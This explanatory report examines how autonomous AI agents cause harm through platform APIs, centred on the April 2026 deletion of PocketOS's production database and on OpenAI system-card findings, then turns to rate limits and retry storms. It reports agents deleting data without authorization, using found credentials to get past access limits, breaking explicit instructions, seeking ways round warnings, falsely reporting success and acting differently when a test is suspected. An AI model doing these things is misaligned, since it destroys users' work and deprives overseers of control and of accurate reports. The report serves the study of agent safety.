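# Failure modes of autonomous AI agents acting through APIs and platform controls

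## How an agent acts through an API, and one deletion step by step

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between them. Businesses use agents to run cloud servers, edit databases, adjust advertising budgets and make payments. An agent does this by sending requests to a platform, which is a service such as a cloud host, payment processor or advertising system that acts on the requests and sets the rules for its own use. Platforms guard against misuse and accidents by limiting how fast a caller can send requests, detecting unusual activity, checking for fraud and suspending accounts. Engineers designed most of these safeguards for people clicking through a website or for scripts that do the same job every night, and agents behave differently from both. In April 2026, an agent deleted a small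 company's entire customer database while working on something else.

### The agent loop and the API request

An agent works in a loop. The program around the model gives it the user's instruction and a list of tools, which are functions the model may call, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model produces text that can include a tool call, which is the name of a tool with its inputs filled in. The program runs the call, adds the result to the earlier text and gives it all back to the model, which produces another call or a final reply. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools or something outside halts it.

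Railway, a cloud host, publishes sample sessions of coding agents using its platform. In one, a user says that a service has just crashed and asks why. The agent first calls a diagnostic assistant, which reports that a database library is missing. With two more calls, the agent edits the file that lists the service's libraries and puts the corrected version online. It then replies that it has fixed the crash. Railway presents the example as a selling point, and most users would probably be pleased, but this user had asked only for the cause, and the agent decided on its own to change the service.

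Most such calls go through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a platform accepts from software. A request is a short message sent over the internet that contains an address, the action the caller wants, the thing to act on, and a credential. The credential is a secret string, often called a token or key, which proves to the platform that the caller may act. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which the platform accepts from anyone who presents them. Read requests only fetch information, such as a list of recent releases, while write requests change something outside the agent. Adding a web address to a site and deleting a database are both writes, and the two requests may differ by only a few words.

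An agent can act on a platform without using tools that the platform's engineers designed for it. Coding agents can usually run any terminal command, including curl, a common program that sends whatever web request the command specifies. With a terminal and a valid token, an agent can take any action the token covers. A platform can offer more limited access by publishing a fixed set of calls through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

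When a request arrives, the platform checks that the credential is genuine and covers the action, then carries it out. The request doesn't have to indicate whether a person, a script or a model wrote it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab described the company's API this way: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". (A mutation is a write in GraphQL, the request language that Railway uses.) Deployment scripts and CI pipelines, the automatic jobs that test and release new code, depend on this predictability. A question such as "are you sure?" would stall a job that runs overnight with nobody there to answer. The platform can omit the question because, in principle, somebody has already thought about the script, tested it and perhaps had a colleague read it.

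An agent composes each request moments before sending it, and the next request follows as soon as the model has produced it. No person intervenes between the model's choice and its effect. A week after the April deletion, Railway (2026) wrote in its list of product changes: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Even when no attacker is involved, an agent can make a new and untested mistake in the middle of an unrelated task, whereas a faulty script repeats the fault its author left in it.

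### The deletion of 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, kept the company's database on Railway and used Cursor, a coding agent since renamed Grok Build, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Crane gave the fullest account of what happened in a post on X the following day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

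The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system required. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to delete a Railway volume, the disk that holds a service's data, to fix the mismatch. It needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove custom web domains from the command line.

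The agent then ran a single curl command that sent Railway's API the token, the volumeDelete instruction and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

It is hard to establish why the agent chose this course. When Crane asked it afterwards, it produced a much-quoted text stating that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that a model generates such an apology from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, so the text is poor evidence of what went on beforehand. If the two environments did share one volume, as one commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News inferred, even a token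 restricted to staging might have been enough to delete it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settled whether the volume was shared.

It is also unclear how much freedom the agent had. In the first post, Crane wrote that it acted "entirely on its own initiative". In a later one, which a Hacker News commenter quoted, Crane wrote that it "wasn't autonomous" and had been in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. If the agent was in plan mode, the read-only restriction failed. Crane had already mentioned in the first post that a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in enforcing that mode in December 2025. In both accounts, no person saw the request before Railway's software carried it out.

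The backups appeared to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, and warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old. Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment processor Stripe kept billing the newest clients, although the restored database had no record of their accounts. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

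The data was recovered, and ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April. The copy of the announcement in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is dated 27 April, probably because of a difference in time zones. Leib also calls that Sunday "the day after the initial incident", but the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's Saturday post said it happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the deletion. Live Science also gave the date as 24 April.

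PocketOS therefore went without three months of records for about two days. Summaries of the case tend to give a different figure. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its register of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, and omits the recovery. Thirty hours was the time between the incident and Crane's account of it, and PocketOS was already running again on the old copy by then. Cooper and Crane both told Leib that the restoration took thirty minutes once they were in direct contact. Neither explained why it had taken two days to reach that point, given that Cooper had answered Crane's first alert on X.

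### Railway's explanation and repairs

Abdelwahab, writing on Tuesday 28 April, disputed little of Crane's sequence of events. The request carried a valid token, and the API ran it as it would have run the same request from a script. Abdelwahab also explained why the deletion looked final, although Railway's website would have let Crane reverse it.

On the dashboard, the website where customers manage their servers, a person who deletes a volume must confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to undo it. In August 2025, eight months before the incident, Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes. Through the API, however, volumeDelete took effect immediately for every caller. Cooper told Leib that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point to the API that lacked the company's delayed-deletion logic. So Railway had already recognized that customers sometimes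 delete volumes by mistake, but it had built the undo period only into the dashboard.

PocketOS had an account token, which has the widest scope, or set of permitted actions and resources, of any Railway token. Abdelwahab listed four levels of access. An account token reaches everything in every workspace its owner belongs to, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment within it. The fourth level, OAuth, lets outside applications act for a user with only the permissions the user has granted. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job required. The existence of project tokens contradicts Crane's claim that Railway had no way to restrict a token by environment. It does not answer Crane's complaint that tokens could not be restricted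 by action, because the first three levels, as Abdelwahab described them, limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Crane thought PocketOS had a token that worked for web domains but could not delete anything. Only OAuth, which Railway meant for third-party applications, came close to offering that.

Railway stores the backups that customers schedule and also makes offsite "disaster backups" for every customer in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. The old API route performed a cascading delete, which removes a record along with everything attached to it. According to Abdelwahab, this made the backups look unavailable in the interface while the data still existed. Cooper mentioned both kinds of backup to Leib but did not say which the engineers used.

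Railway changed the API within days. The API now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, as the dashboard does, and the backups are kept for that time too. Railway said the change was meant to stop a runaway script or an overeager agent from wiping out data "in a single round-trip". The same request today would take the database offline but leave Crane two days to restore it.

Work on tokens went more slowly. In April, Abdelwahab promised only to review how customers create them. In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators can see and revoke every workspace token, which previously only the token's creator could do. This helps teams find forgotten credentials, but it doesn't cover account tokens, the kind the agent had used.

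Some of the other measures in Abdelwahab's post are less relevant to the case than their placement suggests. Cooper had advertised a feature called Guardrails as "very topical", but the two policies it then contained restricted public web domains and public network connections, not deletion. Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's MCP server, where the user logs in through a browser, picks the projects that the agent may touch and leaves no token on disk. The post claimed that with the server's fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set does limit what an agent can do through those tools, but the PocketOS agent instead had a terminal and a stray token, and installing the MCP server would have removed neither.

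The post also recommended Railway's built-in agent, on the grounds that it stages every destructive operation for the user to review. One Hacker News commenter reported asking this agent to enlarge a database volume. The agent said the change was staged and ready, but the commenter then found that the data was gone and the volume had moved from Europe to the United States. This is a single anonymous report with a pasted log, but if it is accurate, a review step is of little use when the description the user reviews is wrong.

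### The dispute over blame

Crane held the two vendors responsible. PocketOS had paid for the most expensive model and written explicit safety rules into its project, as vendors advise, and the agent broke the rules anyway. Crane concluded that instructions in a model's prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. Crane accused Railway of letting one request destroy a volume without confirmation, keeping backups beside the data they protected, issuing tokens that were "effectively root", or all-powerful, and having no recovery plan it could describe. Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message.

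This exasperated many developers. "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" asked one on Hacker News. Programs call APIs, with nobody at the keyboard to confirm. Others in the thread replied that a two-step API is possible and that they had built some. The first request returns a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code, which the second request must include. Amazon's cloud has a comparable "deletion protection" setting, which a caller must switch off with a separate request before deleting anything. Sceptics answered that an agent trying to delete something would look up the second request and send it. One called the problem "a privilege issue, not an execution issue".

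That answer seems right for any confirmation the agent can supply itself. It is less convincing against a text message to Crane's phone, which the agent could not have read. But as another commenter observed, if every destructive call needs a human, nobody can automate deletions, and automation is the reason such calls exist.

The other complaint was about the token. Somebody at PocketOS had left a powerful production credential in a file that a coding agent could open. In the post, Crane took no responsibility for that or for the lack of a recent backup held elsewhere. sungkhum raised the case on Railway's user forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. One reply said customers would be fine if they kept their production key out of "a random file", though the thread also included a wish for scoped keys. *Empty Pockets*, published on The Daily WTF, a site that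 collects software blunders, faulted both the all-powerful tokens and the decision to store one in the code.

Crane's defence was that nobody at PocketOS would have stored the token had they known what it could do, and Abdelwahab's admission about the token page makes that believable. Even so, a token that can remove a live site's web domains is dangerous enough to keep away from an agent. Keeping it away takes more care than the critics implied. One Hacker News commenter restricted a coding agent to certain folders and then asked it to find its own secret key, which it did in a couple of minutes by searching for the characters such keys begin with.

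The commenters also disagreed about whether the agent's part was special. Abdelwahab argued that a person knows the difference between production and staging even where the API treats them alike. A developer in the Hacker News thread thought that a human could "100%" have made the same mistake with a shared volume. People do delete the wrong database, but a person with a failed login in a test system would more likely have asked a colleague for the right password than searched the disk for another key. The nine seconds left nobody time to step in, but they matter less than the headlines suggested, since any script can send one request as quickly.

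On the facts both sides accept, either company could have prevented the loss or made it trivial. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Railway could have offered a token limited to domains, or delayed deletions made through its API as it already did for those made on its website.

### The safeguards the request met

- The safety rules in Cursor and in PocketOS's project were text for the model to read, and could not block a command.
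- Plan mode, if Crane had it on, should have limited the agent to reads, and Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor on the matter.
- The separation of staging from production failed because the agent held a token that worked in both.
- Railway's authentication check passed the request because the token was genuine.
- The scope check passed it because an account token covers every project its owner can reach.
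- A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time, would have made no difference to a single request.
- The confirmation step and the 48-hour undo applied only to deletions on the dashboard, and the agent called the API.
- The volume's own backups vanished from view along with the volume, so PocketOS had to run on a three-month-old copy until Railway's engineers restored the data.

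## How often agents make harmful mistakes

PocketOS lost its database to a single request. Most of the requests an agent sends are harmless, but agents send so many that a low error rate gives less protection than it appears to.

### Small error rates over many calls

Suppose that each tool call has the same probability p of doing harm, and that no call affects the next. One call is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and a series of n calls is harmless throughout with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful call is therefore

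1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent does harm once in a thousand calls, the chance that it does no harm in 2,000 calls is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one harmful call is therefore about 86%. A company running twenty agents that make a hundred calls each faces the same risk. The chance of harm reaches 50% after 693 calls. Reducing the risk over 2,000 calls to 1% would require a rate of about one harmful call in 200,000.

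Real errors are not independent, however. An agent that is mistaken about which server it is working on will probably get the next several calls wrong too. If harmful calls came in runs of ten, the same average rate would mean one run in every 10,000 calls, and the chance of meeting a run within 2,000 calls would fall to about 18%. Most sessions would go better than the formula predicts, and a few would go much worse. Errors can also cluster across customers, because a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who uses it at about the same time.

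An agent may also make a mistake worse while trying to fix it. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the research, note that an agent's errors compound over a series of steps and that it may repeat one before a person notices. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe an agent that found a process overloading the processor and responded by starting more background servers. Here p rises after the first error, so the formula still gives the chance that something goes wrong but underestimates how many harmful calls follow.

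### The failures developers reported

The obvious place to look for a value of p to use in the formula is the record of what has gone wrong in everyday use. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, which are public problem reports, from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. The study covers unintended harm during ordinary work and excludes attacks.

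The researchers rated 150 of the failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe damage that took extensive manual work to repair. Together these 326 make up nearly 60% of the total. In 411 cases the agent degraded a system or stopped it working, in 170 it lost data, and in 101 it caused a security breach. Forty-eight cases cost somebody money, among them a cloud bill that went unnoticed for six months. A single incident can appear in several of these counts, and the same is true of the failure types, of which these were the most common:

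| Failure type | Incidents | Share of 547 | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | Broke an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorization |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Got around an access control or left its permitted area |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Lost track of the state of the project or of earlier constraints |
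| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Reported an action or a check with no evidence of having done it |

"Deception" here describes the agent's output and implies nothing about its intentions.

Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software accounted for over 65% of the incidents. Bug fixing led to 77 destructive operations and setup to 65. These add up to more than 134, so some incidents evidently count under both. Documentation work produced 46 failures of any kind, and work to make code run faster produced 18. The pattern is plausible because fixing or configuring something requires changing it.

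GitHub issues can't establish that bug fixing is riskier than writing documentation. That comparison requires a failure rate for each task, which is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and GitHub doesn't record attempts. Developers rarely file issues about successful tasks. If they give agents ten times as many bugs to fix as documents to write, they will report about ten times as many bug-fixing failures even if the two tasks are equally safe. Popular tools also attract more reports because more people use them, while companies often keep their own accidents private. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge most of these limits, but they also write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", which a collection of failures cannot show.

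The severity figures are more informative because they compare reported failures with one another. Of the reported failures, 65.1% of those in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup were of high or critical severity. The share was below half for documentation and optimization. This comparison still depends on which failures people report.

The same difficulty affects the study's finding that agents unable to finish a task tended to alter the environment or claim success instead of stopping. An agent that stopped and asked for help would have given its user nothing to report, so the study can't measure how often agents stop.

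### What OpenAI measured before release

A developer can measure how often its model makes harmful mistakes by running the same tests on it many times. OpenAI publishes such results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had also noticed that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the session. To correct this, it trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a test to measure whether the training had worked.

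In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported slightly lower scores for three new models than for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The test plants a user's changes and data in the workspace and measures whether the model avoids overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for Sol, the largest of the new models, 0.81 for Terra and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest. If the scores are simple shares of the test runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. When the test also required a correct solution to the task, both models scored 0.44.

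These results come from deliberately difficult tasks, so they are weak evidence of the rate in normal use. Part of the decline may also come from a change in method. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, both in the test and in its products. For GPT-5.6, it relied on training instead so that the model could work more independently.

OpenAI also estimated how Sol would behave in real work. It took internal coding sessions, cut each one off at a certain point, and had Sol produce the next turn while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitoring model graded the result for severity from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI described the absolute rate as low.

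One incident the monitor flagged within the company resembles the PocketOS deletion. A user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, ended their running processes, and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

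### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

The card is dated 9 July 2026. Within days, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and by 12 July the OECD's incident register had an entry on the complaints, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost every file on a Mac, according to the news report *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. The software developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database and wrote that no other model had ever done this.

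Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Programs on a Mac or Linux computer find the user's personal folder through a setting called $HOME. Sottiaux said GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to point this setting at a temporary folder, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the user's personal folder instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). He did not describe the mistake in more detail. One likely cause is that the new value of $HOME applied to one command but not the next, so a command meant to delete the temporary folder deleted the personal folder.

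Most of these deletions happened in full access mode, with both the sandbox and auto review turned off. The sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. In auto review, a second model checks risky commands before they run. Codex turns the sandbox on by default. As OpenAI described them in February, the default settings confine the agent's edits to the current project folder and block its network access, so they should have prevented the loss of a home folder. But an agent that manages cloud servers or advertising accounts needs the network, so its user has to allow at least that access. The sandbox cannot block a harmful request to a platform that the user has allowed the agent to contact.

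The explanation fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's. Companies don't usually keep production databases in a developer's home folder, so $HOME alone doesn't explain how the agent destroyed Lemos's.

OpenAI had warned in the July card that the model could be careless with actions that destroy more than the task requires, and had advised users to supervise it, particularly over long sessions. That advice would have been hard to follow in full access mode, where the agent does not wait for approval. A person watching the screen would have seen the delete command at about the moment it ran.

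According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even with the protections off. The company promised more safeguards and a post-mortem, and began revising its documentation to steer developers towards safer modes.

A competitor's model had made nearly the same mistake seven months earlier. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an analysis of a log from Claude Code, which had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command was meant to remove three project folders, but it also included "~/", which is shorthand for the home folder.

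### Four causes of error

These cases have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The home-folder deletions came from a wrong belief about the environment. The agent was trying to follow a clear enough instruction, but the command did not refer to what the agent thought it did. The PocketOS agent made the same kind of mistake, if it was accurate in later saying that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. Al Hasan and Biswas traced 136 incidents to agents that invented facts about the system they were working on, and 105 to agents that failed to retrieve its real state. In one case, the agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of looking at the live code, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. Agents can avoid many of these errors by checking the current state before acting.

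Checking would not have prevented the deletion of the virtual machines, because Sol had already detected that the names did not match. It treated permission to delete three particular machines as permission to clean up machines in general. OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed.

Like the PocketOS agent, two other agents treated a lack of access as an obstacle to get around, and both used credentials they found. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asked Sol only to keep a job going. When the job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved access tokens and copied them to the machine running the job. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that, while investigating a login error, found secret keys in a settings file and used them in a request of its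 own.

A third cause is that agents break explicit instructions. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without modifying anything that existed. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. Forgetting can explain only some of these violations, though it is more likely in long sessions, where hours of text may follow an early instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 221 broken instructions and only 89 cases of contextual forgetting, so at least 132 of the violations did not involve forgetting as they defined it. In those cases, the agent seems to have had the instruction available and acted against it. The researchers suggest that models give the main task more weight than its restrictions, which is plausible but difficult to establish from users' complaints.

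The last cause is a false report of success, which destroys nothing by itself but keeps people from repairing the damage. In the same incident, the agent told the developer that it had restored the configuration file when the changes were still there, and the developer spent hours looking for the fault. Unsupported claims, forged evidence and unjustified assurances received 189 labels in the study. On a platform that allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, an owner who believes a false report may not check until that period has ended.

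Some of these errors come from the software around the model. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to that software. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a better model would not prevent all of these errors.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Model developers have reason to expect that harmful mistakes will mostly go away. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, calls alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend) "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) support that view. The workplace tests in the table gave a model ambiguous instructions and easily confused items in email, sales and project-management software. The default confirmation policy is a set of instructions telling the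 model when to stop and ask for approval.

| Measure reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in workplace tests, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access refusal | 64% | 19% |
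| Flags at grade 3 or above in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |

Every measure improved except the one that was already at zero. OpenAI wrote the test on warnings after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it. Anthropic's models seem to have improved as well. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's own tests, gives a destructive rate of 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The high rates come from tests that start the model with part of its response already written, and do not describe ordinary use.

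An agent that scored zero in the table may still make destructive mistakes, because a test with no failures in N runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. After 500 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would give an agent a 50% chance of at least one destructive action in about 115 tasks. Sol also scored 0.0% on destructive actions with the confirmation policy on, yet users of the same model family had lost files in July. A clean record with office software is weak evidence that an agent is safe in an unprotected terminal.

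Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate of serious flags would be misleadingly low. OpenAI checked for this by comparing only the tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore looks real, although the check would miss any suspicion that a model left out of its written reasoning.

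Progress has also been uneven from one version to the next. GPT-5.6 was more capable than GPT-5.5, but it overwrote users' work more often and took more actions that users would strongly object to. OpenAI suspected that this was partly due to greater persistence, which customers want in an agent that works alone. Astra reversed most of these increases and was safer by most other measures, but it was flagged more often for searching out credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent got its token. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

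The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's October release on 28 September, less than four weeks after publishing the Astra card. In internal tests, the model had acted deceptively, taken actions without the user's permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. To its credit, OpenAI caught the problem before it reached customers. But a business that upgrades its agent to each new model cannot assume that it will be safer than the last, and new models come quickly. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

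At Astra's remaining error rate of 0.063% per task, the chance of at least one serious flag reaches 50% after about 1,100 tasks. A million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, and a model with half that rate would produce as many over two million tasks. A flag is a monitoring model's judgement, not a confirmed loss, so the real harm may be smaller. It may also be larger, because the simulation graded only one turn of each session and a long task has many turns.

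## Rate limits and spending caps

Models will probably always make some harmful calls, so platforms also need protections that work without recognizing a mistake. The most common is the rate limit, which caps how many requests a caller may send in a given time. Platforms apply it automatically to people, scripts and agents. However, engineers designed it to control server load, and the load a request creates has little to do with the damage it can cause.

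### What rate limits protect

A server can process only so many requests at once, and a limit on each caller helps keep the total within that capacity. GitHub says it sets limits to provide "consistent access for all users" and to prevent abuse.

Limits also help divide a shared service fairly. In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) simulated six customers sharing an API that accepted 60 requests a second. The low-priority customers ran four times as many jobs as the high-priority ones. When every job retried after a refusal, the low-priority customers received about four times as much service. A separate limit for each customer keeps the busiest from crowding out the rest.

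Requests also cost the platform money, and often the customer as well. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for giving agents access to applications. It lists expensive queries, bulk exports and constant polling among the ways a caller can run up costs. It describes agents as "probabilistic callers" that may choose the wrong tool or retry unexpectedly, and it requires limits even on callers with valid credentials.

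### How platforms count requests

The simplest way to limit request rates is a fixed window. The platform counts each caller's requests, refuses any above the limit, and resets the count at the start of every minute or hour. If the limit is 60 writes a minute, an agent can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The platform then accepts 120 writes in two seconds, twice the limit for a full minute.

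A sliding window closes this gap by counting the requests made in the 60 seconds before each new one. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a program that schedules agents sharing one API. The program records the time of every call. Once it has recorded 60 calls in the last minute, it holds the next one until the oldest is a minute old, so no 60-second span can contain more than 60 calls. This method has to store a time for every recent request, while a fixed window stores only one number per caller.

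Large cloud hosts tend to use a token bucket. (These tokens are units of permission, and have nothing to do with credentials.) The bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and the platform refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In a period of t seconds, a caller can spend the tokens that were there at the start, which is at most B, and those that arrive during the period, which is at most rt. The number of requests admitted is therefore at most

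B + rt

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls the refill rate r the sustained rate and the bucket capacity B the burst rate. A bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at one a second allows the same long-run average as a fixed window of 60 requests a minute, but it admits at most 62 requests in any two seconds, while the fixed window could admit 120. If the bucket starts full, it can still admit 120 requests in the first minute.

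If the platform uses a token bucket that holds 100 requests and refills at 10 per second, it admits up to 100 + 10 × 9 = 190 requests in nine seconds. The PocketOS agent needed only one, and a limit low enough to refuse the first request would refuse every request.

An agent that stays within a low rate limit can also do a lot of harm overnight. At 60 writes a minute, it can make 28,800 writes in eight hours while its owner sleeps. If one write in a thousand is harmful, that is about 29 harmful writes.

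### Refusals and retries

A platform that refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit normally returns status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a Retry-After value giving the number of seconds to wait. On the Azure cloud, a caller that retries too early gets another refusal and a new waiting time, according to Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*. Some Azure services also return 429 when another operation has locked the resource, so an agent that assumes the code always means it has sent too many requests may misdiagnose the problem.

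Kosorin and colleagues note that the major providers of language models count refused requests towards the limit, so a caller that ignores the waiting time and keeps trying can use up its allowance on refusals.

Well-behaved software waits longer after each failure, a practice called exponential backoff, and adds a random delay. In the version that Agyemang and colleagues use, the wait before retry k, counting from zero, is

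min(d_max, d_base × 2^k + U)

where d_base is the basic delay, d_max is the longest allowed and U is a random time between zero and d_base. With a basic delay of one second, the first four waits are 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 8–9 seconds. A Retry-After value from the platform replaces the calculated wait.

Without the random part, agents that fail at the same moment would all retry at the same moment. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, includes a simulation of 100 agents against a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each agent retries once a second, they send 6,000 requests a minute. Even with perfect coordination, the provider would need almost seven minutes to serve each agent once. In the formula above, U never exceeds the basic delay, so 100 agents that failed together would still retry within about a second of one another. Choosing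 the whole wait at random, between zero and the exponential delay, spreads them out much further.

Agents can also multiply retries unintentionally. Many client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to call an API, retry failed requests automatically. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default. If a platform's library does the same, each tool call can produce three requests. If the model sees the final error and tries the tool twice more, the total can reach nine. Some of the earlier requests may have succeeded, with only the reply lost, so careful platforms accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request.

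A refused request can itself cause harm if it comes halfway through a job. An agent might delete a table's old records and then reach its limit before writing the new ones. Agyemang and colleagues observe that a coding agent that loses access to its model mid-session has usually changed files already and typically cannot recover. A person would remember what was left to do.

### Retry storms

Retries are most dangerous when a service has already slowed down. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background interference reduces its capacity to 600. Requests begin to fail, callers send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still too high, so requests keep failing and callers keep retrying. The paper counts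 four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade as failures of this type, which continue after their original cause is gone.

Zhang and Wang reproduced the effect on a server running a language model, the kind of service agents depend on. Calls normally arrived at 60% of the server's capacity. The researchers raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to normal. Each simulated client gave up on a call after two minutes and retried up to three times, so one call could become four requests, and the normal load could grow to 2.4 times capacity (4 × 0.6). The server answered none of the calls that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge. With retries turned off, it recovered in eight or nine minutes.

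Having the server drop work for clients that had given up did not restore service in any run. A retry typically waited in the queue for almost its full two minutes, so the server started on it less than half a second before the client gave up again. The size of the surge also mattered. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, all three models that the researchers tested recovered despite the retries.

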